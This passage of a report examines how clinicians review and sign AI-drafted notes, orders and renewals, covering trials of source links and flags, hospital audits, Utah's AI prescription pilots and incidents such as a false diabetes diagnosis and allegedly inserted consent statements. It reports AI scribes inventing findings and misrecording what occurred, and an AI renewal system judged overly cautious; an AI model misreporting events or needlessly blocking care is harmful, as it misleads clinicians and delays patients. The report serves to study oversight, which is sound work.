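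A real, unretracted paper can still rest on studies that don't exist. NDTV's *Thousands of medical papers found citing studies that never existed* reports that an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, found fabricated references in nearly 3,000 of them. The share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. A clinician who opened the cited paper would miss this problem, as would a lookup of that paper alone.

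Having a second AI judge the source does not fully solve the problem, because AI models are also swayed by how a document looks. Khaleej Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* describes an experiment in which models accepted fabricated information from about 32% of sources overall. The figure was almost 47% when the fabrication appeared in what looked like a hospital note, and many of the entries on an evidence list will be hospital notes.

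### Warnings on doubtful sentences

Software can also point to the parts of a draft that most need checking. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) marks sentences in an AI summary that the source probably doesn't support, and sentences in the source that look important but are missing from the summary. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, some with these flags and some without, assigned at random.

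In the paper's main result, the share of omissions brought to the clinician's attention rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, with no increase in review time. However, this counts every omission the software flagged, even if the clinician took no notice. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance. An automated check of the edited summaries found that editing had reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points in both groups, so there is no sign that the flags got more of the missing content into the final text.

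The result was similar for invented content. Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the unsupported sentences with flags and 47% without them. But the flags probably don't explain the difference, because with flags on, clinicians edited the unsupported sentences the software had missed about as often as those it had flagged (58% and 51%).

False alarms may be part of the reason. Each review with flags had about 25 marks for omissions, and fewer than one in five pointed to a true omission by the study's standard. The clinicians' own marks were no more precise, which suggests that people disagree about what a summary should include. All three clinicians were co-authors of the paper, and they used an earlier version of the software. One said they rewrote most of the summaries from scratch, so flags could have made little difference to those summaries.

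### Choices for the approval screen

Even on this evidence, the source passage is worth showing beside the change. Showing it made lay readers faster and more accurate, clinicians like it, and few people will look at the source otherwise. The passage needs enough surrounding text to show what it is about. For the metformin order, the screen should show the label's advice for every eGFR range, so that the doctor can see which one covers her patient. It should also show his recent eGFR results with their dates, including any the AI did not use, such as Wednesday's.

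Some indirect evidence favors flagging claims that have no source. When physicians saw no support for a wrong answer from CORA, they resisted it in 23 of 25 cases. But without support, they also rejected its advice in 33 of the 50 decisions where they were wrong and CORA was right. Flagging a true statement may therefore do harm. An order contains only a few claims, so the software could search again for a source for any unsupported claim before anyone reviews it. In a long summary, a hospital might flag only drugs, doses, diagnoses and test results, because a doctor who sees 25 flags per document will soon stop reading them.

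The clinician could also enter her own judgement before the screen shows the AI's suggestion. She would see the eGFR results, choose to stop, reduce or continue metformin, and then see the draft. Chanda and colleagues used this order for everyone, so their study can't show whether it protects against bad advice. It didn't stop some physicians from giving up right answers, but it did record their first opinions, without which nobody could have counted the reversals. If a doctor who chose "continue" then signs an order to stop, the software can prompt her to explain what changed her mind. Deciding first takes time and makes no sense for a visit note, but it could suit high-risk orders or a random sample of ordinary ones.

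A rule that clinicians must open a source before signing would target unread citations, but clinicians could open the page without reading it, and a hospital that logs the click may mistake it for a check. The CORA study had a stricter requirement, that physicians rate every source before they could go on, and some were still misled. Parambath and colleagues reported that their participants valued being able to check only the statements that mattered to them, which a blanket rule would take away.

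A narrower requirement might keep most of the benefit. For an order that starts, stops or changes a drug, the screen could open the one source the decision depends on and ask the clinician a question which that source answers, such as what the label advises at this patient's latest eGFR. Chanda and colleagues likewise propose testing designs that require an explicit check before a physician revises her answer, and designs that show whether a source proves a claim or is only about the same subject.

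They also describe an experiment that would separate these effects. Researchers would pair right and wrong advice with evidence that supports it, evidence that is only on the same topic, evidence that contradicts it, or no evidence. For sign-off, the experiment should measure how many planted errors remain in the signed orders, how many correct drafts reviewers spoil, and how long they take. Some of the planted errors should be outdated results, which reviewers can't detect from the links in the draft.

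Such a trial would have to be larger than most of those above. Bedi and colleagues, for example, had 37 reviews with flags and 38 without. In the experiment with patient messages, at least 65% of physicians failed to deal adequately with each planted error. If source links cut that to 50%, researchers would need about 170 faulty drafts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They would need more in practice, because drafts reviewed by the same doctor are not independent.

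## Records and surveys of approval in working hospitals

Routine use already produces enough AI drafts for a much larger study. During a two-month pilot in the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California used an AI scribe to create 7,545 clinic notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians evaluated 356 of the drafts (4.7%). They rated the harm each error could do if left uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

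| Error in the draft | Meaning | Drafts affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Left out something the physician would have written | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | Added something nobody had discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | Misreported or misattributed something from the visit | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | Could lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

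About two-thirds of the drafts had no reported problem, and 19 (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. The physician gave a 5 to the error in one draft, which wrongly stated that a patient should continue the current dose of metformin. Another draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were more often serious (9 of 41, compared with 7 of 64 omissions), though these numbers are small.

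If the 5.3% rate held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 had a serious error. That estimate assumes the 356 evaluated drafts resembled the rest, and there are reasons to doubt that they did. The physicians were volunteers who wanted to try the scribe. The hospital asked each to evaluate 20 drafts, but most did fewer despite reminders. Doctors might have skipped evaluations on their busiest days, when the drafts may also have been worse, or made a point of reporting drafts that annoyed them.

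The sample also gave too little weight to the heaviest users. One physician created 809 notes in the pilot and another only 10, but the median physician evaluated 11. Because the physicians evaluated notes from their own visits, usually within hours, they could report only the errors they noticed, so the true number of omissions could well be higher.

The ratings apply to the drafts, not the signed notes. Taylor and colleagues did not check whether the physicians corrected the 19 drafts with serious errors before signing. The pilot is therefore good evidence that drafts contain errors that need correcting, but it does not show how many of them the physicians caught.

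### Edited, unedited and discarded drafts

The scribe's vendor measured how much of each draft the physicians changed. They changed 9.0% of the words in the typical note, and 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) went into the record unedited. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4%, about four times as much as family doctors, but the 34.4% figure comes from only 21 notes.

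Since about two-thirds of the evaluated drafts had no reported problem, physicians could have left far more than 14.9% of drafts unedited without missing anything. If serious errors were as common in the 143 unedited notes as in the evaluated drafts, about 8 would have had one. The real number would be lower if physicians tended to leave good drafts alone, and higher if they skipped edits because they were in a hurry. Edits and error ratings for the same notes would help to settle this, but Taylor and colleagues do not report them.

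The hospital also depended on the vendor for these figures and, because of technical problems, received them for only 960 of the 7,545 notes. A hospital that wants to study its own sign-off needs to keep its own copies of each draft and the signed version.

Physicians often reject AI drafts of messages to patients altogether. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 messages that 100 physicians answered over 16 weeks at a large academic hospital. For each message, the physician could start from the AI's draft or from a blank reply. They chose the draft for 58% of replies, and 43% of those kept a large part of its text, so about a quarter of all replies relied heavily on the AI's wording.

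Those replies took 153 seconds on average, compared with 157 seconds for replies that started blank, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Evidently, not all the physicians who kept the AI's text approved it at a glance. But these times cover the whole reply, including reading the patient's question, not just the time between seeing the draft and approving it. The average could also include some replies that took five minutes and others that took ten seconds.

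In an earlier study at Stanford, 162 clinicians used such drafts at a mean rate of 20%, according to the review *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals*. They still reported a lower workload. The low rate is reassuring in that a discarded draft can't put an error in the record. But the rate doesn't show how carefully clinicians read the drafts they kept, and some of the drafts they discarded may have been better than what they wrote.

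### What clinicians report about their own checking

Surveys let researchers ask staff directly about checking. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, and its affiliated university between January and March 2026. They invited 315 people and analysed answers from 126: 34 attending physicians, 36 residents, 36 nurses and 20 public health specialists. Of these, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly to write referral letters and discharge summaries. Four-fifths of the residents were regular users, compared with about a third of the attending physicians.

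The regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of the AI's outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Almost two-thirds (36 of 56) had found at least one clinically relevant error, which the questionnaire defined as one that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if uncorrected, such as a wrong dose, an invented finding or a missing diagnosis. Respondents answered only yes or no, so the results don't show which of these errors they found or how often.

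People tend to overstate how carefully they work, so the true share of checked outputs may be lower than 70.3%. But the rest did not necessarily go into the record unread. A doctor might read a translated appointment letter quickly and save line-by-line checks for a list of medications. The survey can't distinguish this sensible selection from carelessness.

Users who trusted the AI's accuracy more tended to check less. Users who had found a relevant error checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% among those who had not. Stoiacovici and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI fail may make people more careful. It is just as plausible that people who check more outputs find more errors. Some of the 20 users who had never found an error may have signed an output that contained one without noticing.

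The survey covered publicly available tools that staff used on their own initiative, and nearly nine in ten regular users worked with ChatGPT. Only about one in five respondents knew of any hospital guidance on using these tools. When a doctor copies text from such a tool into the chart, the hospital's system cannot identify it as AI-written unless she says so. Its audit log will show a note that she apparently typed or pasted. A hospital that studies sign-off only in its official software may therefore miss much of the AI text in its records.

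### The time it takes to review sixty changes

Suppose a clinician receives 60 AI-suggested changes a day, including notes, orders, refills and replies. At 240 words a minute, she can read about 40 words in ten seconds, which is enough for a short order but not for the laboratory result and label passage it is based on. In ninety seconds, she could usually open both.

| Time spent on each change | Total for 60 changes | Share of an eight-hour day |
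|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 minutes | 2% |
| 90 seconds | 90 minutes | 19% |
| 90 seconds for 10 high-risk changes, 10 seconds for the other 50 | 23 minutes 20 seconds | 5% |

The regular users in Timișoara estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes of documentation a day. Checking every change for 90 seconds would take more than three times that long. Reserving the 90-second check for ten high-risk changes would still use up roughly all the time saved. The comparison is loose because the 26 minutes is the users' own estimate and concerns a different mix of work, but it shows why a hospital that bought AI tools to save time is unlikely to get 90 seconds of review for every change.

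The extra 80 minutes might still be worthwhile. If 5.3% of the changes had a serious error, as in the notes that UC Davis physicians evaluated, the clinician would face about three a day. If the longer review caught all of them and the shorter review caught none, catching each serious error would take about 25 extra minutes. Many hospitals would accept that to catch a wrong drug order. However, the experiments with planted errors suggest that longer review would catch only some of the errors, so the extra time per error caught would be higher.

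The timing of the review also matters. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, point out that a scribe can finish its note only after the visit, so the clinician has to check it against her memory of the conversation, which is harder at the end of a clinic with several similar patients. They also argue that selling a tool as a way to save time leads people to expect quick checking, even if nobody says so. Most drafts will seem good enough, and careful review will start to feel like a delay.

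The article is a commentary and does not measure any of this. But the calculation supports its main recommendation that a hospital relying on review for safety should treat review as work and set aside time for it. If 60 careful checks don't fit in the day, telling clinicians to be more careful won't help, but the hospital can reduce the number of suggestions, share them among more people or accept that some will get only a glance.

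### Reading an audit log

An audit log could record when the clinician opened the metformin draft, what she changed, whether she opened the eGFR result and when she signed. From this, a hospital can calculate how long the draft was open and how much of the AI's text she kept. It can also find patterns across entries, such as a clinician who signs 40 notes in two minutes at the end of every shift.

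Log entries for two approvals could be identical even if only one of the doctors knew the patient's case. Suppose two doctors each sign the order to stop metformin after eight seconds, without opening the result. One has never seen the patient. The other called the laboratory that morning, discussed the eGFR of 28 with the patient and decided to stop the drug, so she only needed to confirm that the draft said so.

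Logs are most reliable for ruling something out. A clinician who opened a 600-word note only once, for three seconds, did not read it all in the EHR, though she may have read the text in the scribe's own app before it reached the EHR. Logs can't establish that she read a passage, understood it or noticed that a result was missing.

An accurate tool should also lead to fast approval. If a vendor improves its scribe, editing and review times should both fall, just as they would if clinicians had stopped paying attention. Taylor and colleagues propose monitoring the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes to detect changes in vigilance early. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but a change in either share is only a reason for the hospital to investigate further.

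To find out why editing fell, the hospital could check a random monthly sample of signed notes against their drafts, the charts and any recordings of the visits. If the drafts contain fewer errors than before, the fall in editing is good news. If they contain as many errors and more of them reach the signed notes, review has become weaker. The hospital could also compare the time clinicians spent on drafts that proved wrong and on those that proved right. If the times don't differ over several hundred drafts, the clinicians probably weren't noticing the errors, although the edits may show that they fixed them quickly.

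Vendors usually can't evaluate their products directly in customers' hospitals. Biro, Pines and colleagues (2026), in *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, explain that vendors have little access to hospitals' operational data, so they often rely on indirect measures such as how much clinicians use the product. (One author works for Suki, which sells an AI scribe.) Heavy use shows that clinicians like the tool or find it convenient, but not whether they use it carefully. Biro, Pines and colleagues therefore want hospitals to run their own evaluations, but concede that most American health care organisations outside the major academic centres may be unable to test the underlying models. Those organisations would have to depend on results from vendors and academic centres, even though the same product can perform differently from one hospital to another.

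### Feedback after launch

Many AI tools include a button for reporting bad output, which costs the hospital far less than an audit. The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built one into an AI assistant inside its Epic software. The assistant answers questions from the patient's record, drafts parts of notes and links to its sources. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians and the hospital-wide launch that followed.

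The pilot physicians rated only 47 (5.8%) of the 815 assistant replies they could have rated, 25 positively and 22 negatively. Omission was the most common reason they gave for a negative rating. They reported only one hallucination, a statement that the team was considering palliative care, which the physician said was true but was not in the record. They gave no feedback on the 73 conversations that began with a request to draft part of a note, which are the closest to sign-off.

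Some of the ratings are also misleading. One physician gave a reply a thumbs-up and then wrote that it had failed to report an eye operation accurately, so a dashboard that counted thumbs-up ratings would record the error as a success.

Between May and October 2025, after the launch, 1,028 people used the assistant in 14,910 conversations. Griot and colleagues report less feedback than in the pilot. Pilot volunteers know that the developers want their opinion, but a nurse who starts using the tool in month four may see no reason to give one. Clinicians may also have stayed silent because the answers were good enough. Either way, the hospital learned less about errors as more people began to rely on the tool. Griot and colleagues recommend automated monitoring to make up for the missing feedback, using signals such as the time before a user's next question.

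Saint-Luc had a formal process to support the button. The project team reviewed reported incidents monthly, and a group of physicians tried out each new model before everyone received it. Other deployments may have less oversight. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians, though nearly all had involved doctors in development and early testing. Yesil does not name the review, so its selection of studies is hard to assess.

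Even if the summary is accurate, a mechanism missing from a published study may exist in the hospital. Researchers often describe how a tool was developed and launched but leave out the committee that later oversees it. The sample is also small. If 22% of all deployments had such a mechanism, a random sample of 12 would include none about one time in twenty. The summary is better evidence that researchers fail to report oversight than that hospitals abandon it. Either way, a hospital looking for a proven method to copy is unlikely to find one in these studies.

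### Withdrawing physician review in Utah

In Utah's programme for AI prescription renewals, physicians check every case at first, and the state lets a company stop these checks once its AI has a sufficient record. The first pilot, run by Doctronic, began in January 2026. Patients confirm their identity and answer questions from a chatbot, which looks up their prescription in a national pharmacy database (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The chatbot can then renew the prescription or pass the patient to a doctor.

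The programme covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions and costs the patient $4 per renewal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change the treatment or renew a controlled substance. Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they have gone. The AI then works alone and involves a clinician only when its own rules require it.

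Published accounts differ on these terms. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes review for the first 250 patients and does not mention groups of medicines. If that means 250 patients in total, the 190 drugs would average little more than one case each. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, rather than review the next 1,000.

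After seven months, Doctronic was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner must authorise every request, and had not reached the stage at which the AI works alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported about three months after the launch that nobody had notified the office of a serious safety incident. The office also had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

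#### Results so far

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. Doctronic reports a figure of 97% because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it, which means the second physician approved about two-thirds of the cases the first had questioned. Physicians disagree, so some of the first reviewers' doubts were probably unnecessary. But a company looking for errors would want to investigate every doubt, and the 91% figure is more relevant for that purpose.

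Later figures come from data that Doctronic gave the state and that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns after both physicians disagreed with the AI. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state, which had previously relied on Doctronic's own physicians.

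In a separate pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion Health's AI to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Physicians then review a random sample each month. Doctronic's figures of 91% and 97% are both below the first threshold, though the two companies' drugs and counting methods may not be comparable. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported in October that the state's pilots also included the companies Nolla and August AI, and that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

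#### How much 250 cases can prove

Reviewing 250 cases is enough to find common errors but not rare ones. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 500 renewals. The chance that the first 250 cases include none is 0.998²⁵⁰, or about 61%. After another 1,000 reviewed cases, that chance falls to about 8%. These figures hold only if the physicians recognise every mistake they review, and evidence from experiments makes that doubtful.

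The count also applies only to the system that the physicians reviewed. They judged 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications. The change might spare patients needless delays, but the new version would approve cases that the old one passed to a doctor, and the old version's record of safe renewals would not cover those cases. A hospital that copied Utah's design would need to restart the count, at least for the newly approved cases, whenever it changed the model, the prompt or the rules for escalation.

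Agreement between the AI and a physician means less if both lack the same information. Fierce Healthcare notes that the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on what the AI had gathered. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found nothing in the public materials to show that Doctronic's system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. If it can't, a patient who doesn't know that her eGFR has fallen to 28 could ask to renew her metformin and answer every question honestly. The AI would approve the renewal, the reviewing physician might well agree, and the case would count towards the record that allows the company to stop the reviews.

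The same researchers report that Utah's agreement relieves Doctronic of the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it on request. The company has to send the state regular reports, but the totals in them don't show what information the AI had about a particular patient. If that patient were later harmed, an investigator would need a record of her answers, the pharmacy data and the version of the AI that approved the renewal.

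## Incidents in which approval or evidence was missing

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his mid-20s who was invited to a diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes, although he had never had the disease. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and the two of them looked through his history. He then requested his full record and found that the entry introducing the diagnosis was labelled "generated by Annie AI".

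Annie, made by the company Anima Health, suggests summaries and diagnostic codes for documents that arrive at a GP practice (a family doctor's surgery). The entry appeared around the time the man went to hospital with severe tonsillitis. It listed chest pain, shortness of breath, probable angina from coronary artery disease, and type 2 diabetes, along with drugs and doses, but didn't mention tonsillitis. The patient and several of his other records contradicted these details. The hospital's address, given as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City", was also fictitious.

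An NHS representative, Matthew Noble, told *Fortune* that a medical summariser on staff at the practice had spotted the mistake in the draft and started to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. He called this a one-off human error. This is the NHS's account, not an independent finding, and no investigation of the case appears to have been published since. The account does not explain why the software produced the false summary, and Anima did not answer *Fortune*'s questions. At the time, the company was seeking registration in a stricter class of medical device.

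The known harm was an evening of worry and an unnecessary invitation, which presumably came from the false entry. The harm could have been worse if an emergency doctor had relied on the listed heart disease and drugs.

Signature binding would have let the practice prove who approved the uncorrected text, but the signature would still have been valid. Showing the final text again before accepting the signature might have prevented the error, since this reviewer already knew what was wrong with it. Requiring a credentialed clinician might also have helped. *Fortune* reports that a clinician must review the output of tools in Annie's device class, whereas practices often have administrative staff do the summarising. Noble did not describe this reviewer's qualifications.

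Evidence binding would have been more likely to prevent the error. If every diagnosis had to cite a passage in the hospital's letter, software could have rejected the draft, because a letter about tonsillitis would have no passage supporting a diagnosis of diabetes. But the address in "Health City" looks like placeholder text from a sample document, so Annie may have accurately summarised the wrong file instead of inventing a history from the right one. A hash of the input would show which file Annie used. To prevent a wrong-file error, the software would also have to confirm that the document belonged to the patient.

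### A disputed record of consent

A California lawsuit concerns a sentence about the recording of the visit. Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in late November 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He wants the court to let him represent other patients too.

*Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) describes a lawsuit over Sharp's use of Abridge, an AI scribe it adopted in April 2025. Saucedo, a patient, says he learned only from reading his notes that Abridge had recorded his July appointment. The complaint alleges that patients' charts stated that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented", although nobody had asked them. It also says that the clinic apologised to Saucedo, acknowledged the recording and told him that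 the audio could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. It estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to its recording. Sharp said it could not comment on pending litigation.

Accounts of the complaint differ on where the consent statements came from. De Marco reports the claim that Abridge inserted them automatically, while HealthExec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* reports that the clinic is accused of documenting consent instead of asking for it. If the software added a standard sentence, the clinician who signed the note approved a claim that nobody in the room had made. If staff entered the false statement, better checking of the AI's output would not have removed it.

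Patients have since brought a similar case against two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* reports that they filed it in federal court on 8 April 2026, also over recordings by Abridge. The coverage of this case and the one against Sharp reports allegations but no court finding on whether the notes were false.

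If the allegations are correct, a digital signature would have identified the clinician who approved each consent statement but would not have prevented any of the statements. It might even have made things harder for patients, because a hospital could present the signed statement as strong evidence that the patient had agreed.

The audio may not contain a genuine consent, because a patient should agree before the recording starts. Software that omitted the statement of consent unless it found the patient agreeing in the audio could therefore leave out a true statement. The vendor may also delete the audio within weeks, and a hash would not restore it. Keeping the audio for longer would help an investigator, but would worsen the intrusion on a patient who never agreed.

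The app could keep its microphone locked until the patient agreed on a tablet, and the note could cite a separate entry recording that consent. This evidence binding would probably have prevented the alleged fault, unless staff tapped the tablet on patients' behalf.

### Errors that patients found in 2026

Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reports that Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to the use of an AI scribe at her first appointment. She later found that a letter from her urologist to her family doctor said she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms. She had never taken them. The letter also suggested that the mushrooms could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury at the time and feared that the claim about drug use could damage her case.

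The urologist apologised and corrected the letter. She thought the error came from dictation or transcription but could not determine exactly how it had happened. A signature would have added little, since nobody disputed whose letter it was. She lacked a saved transcript and draft, each tied to the letter she sent. If the transcript contained "mushrooms", the speech software had probably misheard something. Otherwise, the language model or a person had added the claim later. Checking the letter against the transcript could have caught a claim invented by the model, but not a misheard word, which would also have appeared in the transcript.

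The filing of a letter or note may not show whether anyone reviewed it. In *Lost in 'transcription'* (McDonald, 2026), the Australian medical insurer MDA National tells doctors that AI-generated notes count as reviewed and approved once they are in the patient's record, whether or not the doctor has checked them. This settles who is responsible for a note, but it gives an investigator no evidence of what the doctor did.

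*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes similar cases that England's patient watchdog collected. One scribe dropped the first word of the test result "null demyelination", which led the patient to believe they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded that a doctor had advised continuing Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. In a fourth case, the summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

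Evidence binding would have worked better in some of the four incidents than in others. Software looking for a source for the Prozac advice would have found none. A crude check could have approved the nerve damage mistake, because the word "demyelination" appears in the test result. In the migraine prescription case, the letter contained no claim to check, so the software would have had to search the transcript for instructions missing from the letter.

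*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), a report by the watchdog Healthwatch, draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories that people volunteered. Several of these people had noticed errors that a health professional had missed. One, who worked in health care, spotted a misdiagnosis in a summary and says staff then called it a typo. Another found the clinic's letter more accurate than some earlier ones.

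These stories don't show how common the errors are, because people with a complaint are more likely to write in and errors that nobody notices go unreported. Healthwatch itself considers it unclear whether AI scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests instead of complaints. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that scribes recommended by the provincial government regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information. But the tests used only two simulated conversations, so they don't show the error rate in real clinics either.

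A better count may come from ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation that opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). However, a few months of voluntary reports are unlikely to show how often such errors occur.

### Valid signatures without a case review

The American health insurer Cigna is a clearer example of approval without review, although its software was a simple matching program and the decisions concerned payment, not treatment. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated a system called PXDX, which checked each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted as reasons for it. When there was no match, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to one of Cigna's doctors to sign.

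According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patients' files. One former Cigna doctor described clicking through 50 denials in ten seconds.

One of the denied claims was for Nick van Terheyden's $350 blood test. His doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. Cigna denied the claim as not medically necessary in a letter signed by a medical director. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor reviewed his record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

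Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PXDX let its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had designed the system to speed up payment, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody lost care. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna plan members later sued, alleging that the company had not conducted the thorough and fair reviews that California requires. The reporting rests on documents and interviews, so it is stronger evidence than the complaint alone, but it is not a court finding.

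Nobody disputes that the signers were real doctors with authority to sign, and signature binding would have confirmed this in all 300,000 cases. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, or roughly 3,000 per working day. The German limit of 250 "comfort" signatures per PIN entry would have required that doctor to enter a PIN only about a dozen times a day. Trustworthy timestamps would at least have let a regulator see the pace without leaked spreadsheets.

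A signed evidence list could also have shown the regulator that each denial was based on a code and an entry in Cigna's table, with nothing from the patient's file. But requiring the list to include the file might not have changed the decisions, because the software could attach it automatically and the doctor could still approve 50 denials in ten seconds. For the second denial in van Terheyden's case, a doctor did consult the records but used them to support an unreasonable conclusion.

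### One faulty calculator in thousands of practices

Although it did not involve AI, a fault in English GP software shows what can happen when shared logic contains an error. QRISK2 estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and doctors use the score to help decide whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The company TPP had built the calculator into SystmOne, its record system for GP practices.

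The QRISK2 calculator was already missing some clinical codes when it became part of SystmOne. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that TPP then made further errors when translating its codes into the set SystmOne used. As a result, the calculator could misread a patient's medical history. TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

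Geddes explains in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the practices, that the fault arose when the calculator filled in its fields from the patient's record. Scores since 2009 might be wrong. Scores were unaffected if the doctor cleared the fields and typed in the information by hand, or used the online version. Filling in the fields automatically was more convenient, so doctors had little reason to repeat the work by hand.

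TPP identified the errors in April 2016. The medicines regulator learned of them on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May, according to Management in Practice. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported that TPP then disabled the tool at the regulator's direction, and the regulator planned to examine whether the tool should have stayed active for so long. In June, MHRA (2016) judged the overall risk to patients low and confirmed that TPP had fixed the fault.

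Most of the wrong scores were slightly too high or too low, but a small error mattered if it moved a patient across a treatment threshold. For example, a doctor might not have offered a statin to someone with a true risk of 12% and a calculated risk of 9%, because English guidance recommended considering the drug above 10%. None of these accounts identifies a heart attack or stroke caused by the fault, though such a link would be very hard to prove for any one patient.

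A signature on the code translation would have identified who approved it, but that person would probably have approved it in good faith. Evidence binding would have helped much more with the repair, because TPP recalculated the scores using patients' current data. A rise from 8% to 12% might have been due to the old error, five more years of age, or a new illness. For patients already taking statins, the drug had lowered the cholesterol value used in the calculation. NHS England's clinical directors suggested telling these patients that nobody knew their correct untreated score.

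If SystmOne had saved the inputs and the version of the code translation with each score, TPP could have repeated the original calculation correctly. Doctors would then have known which treatment decisions the fault might have changed. To prevent the fault, somebody would have had to compare the results of the built-in calculator and the online version on the same patients, ideally including some with each relevant condition. A signed evidence list could have required those test results before TPP released the tool.

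### What each binding could have done

A digital signature alone would not have reliably prevented the fault in any of these cases. Evidence binding could have prevented some of the faults, but only if software or a person had also compared the claim with its source and acted on the result.

| Case | Signature binding | Evidence binding | Needed to prevent the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| False diabetes diagnosis, London | Traceable to the person who saved the wrong version | Could have prevented it | Rejection of diagnoses with no passage in this patient's letter |
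| Recorded consent, Sharp (alleged) | Traceable to the clinician who signed | Could have prevented it | A consent entry before the microphone unlocks |
| Psychedelic mushrooms, Australia | Little benefit, as the signer was known | Traceable; preventable only if the claim was missing from the transcript | Careful reading by the doctor before sending |
| "Null demyelination", England | Traceable | Could have prevented it | A check of the whole result, not single words |
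| Claim denials, Cigna | Would have exposed the speed of signing | Would have exposed the lack of patient files | Time and a duty to review each case |
| Heart risk scores, QRISK2 | Traceable to whoever approved the code translation | Would have let TPP repeat each calculation | Comparison with the correct calculator before release |

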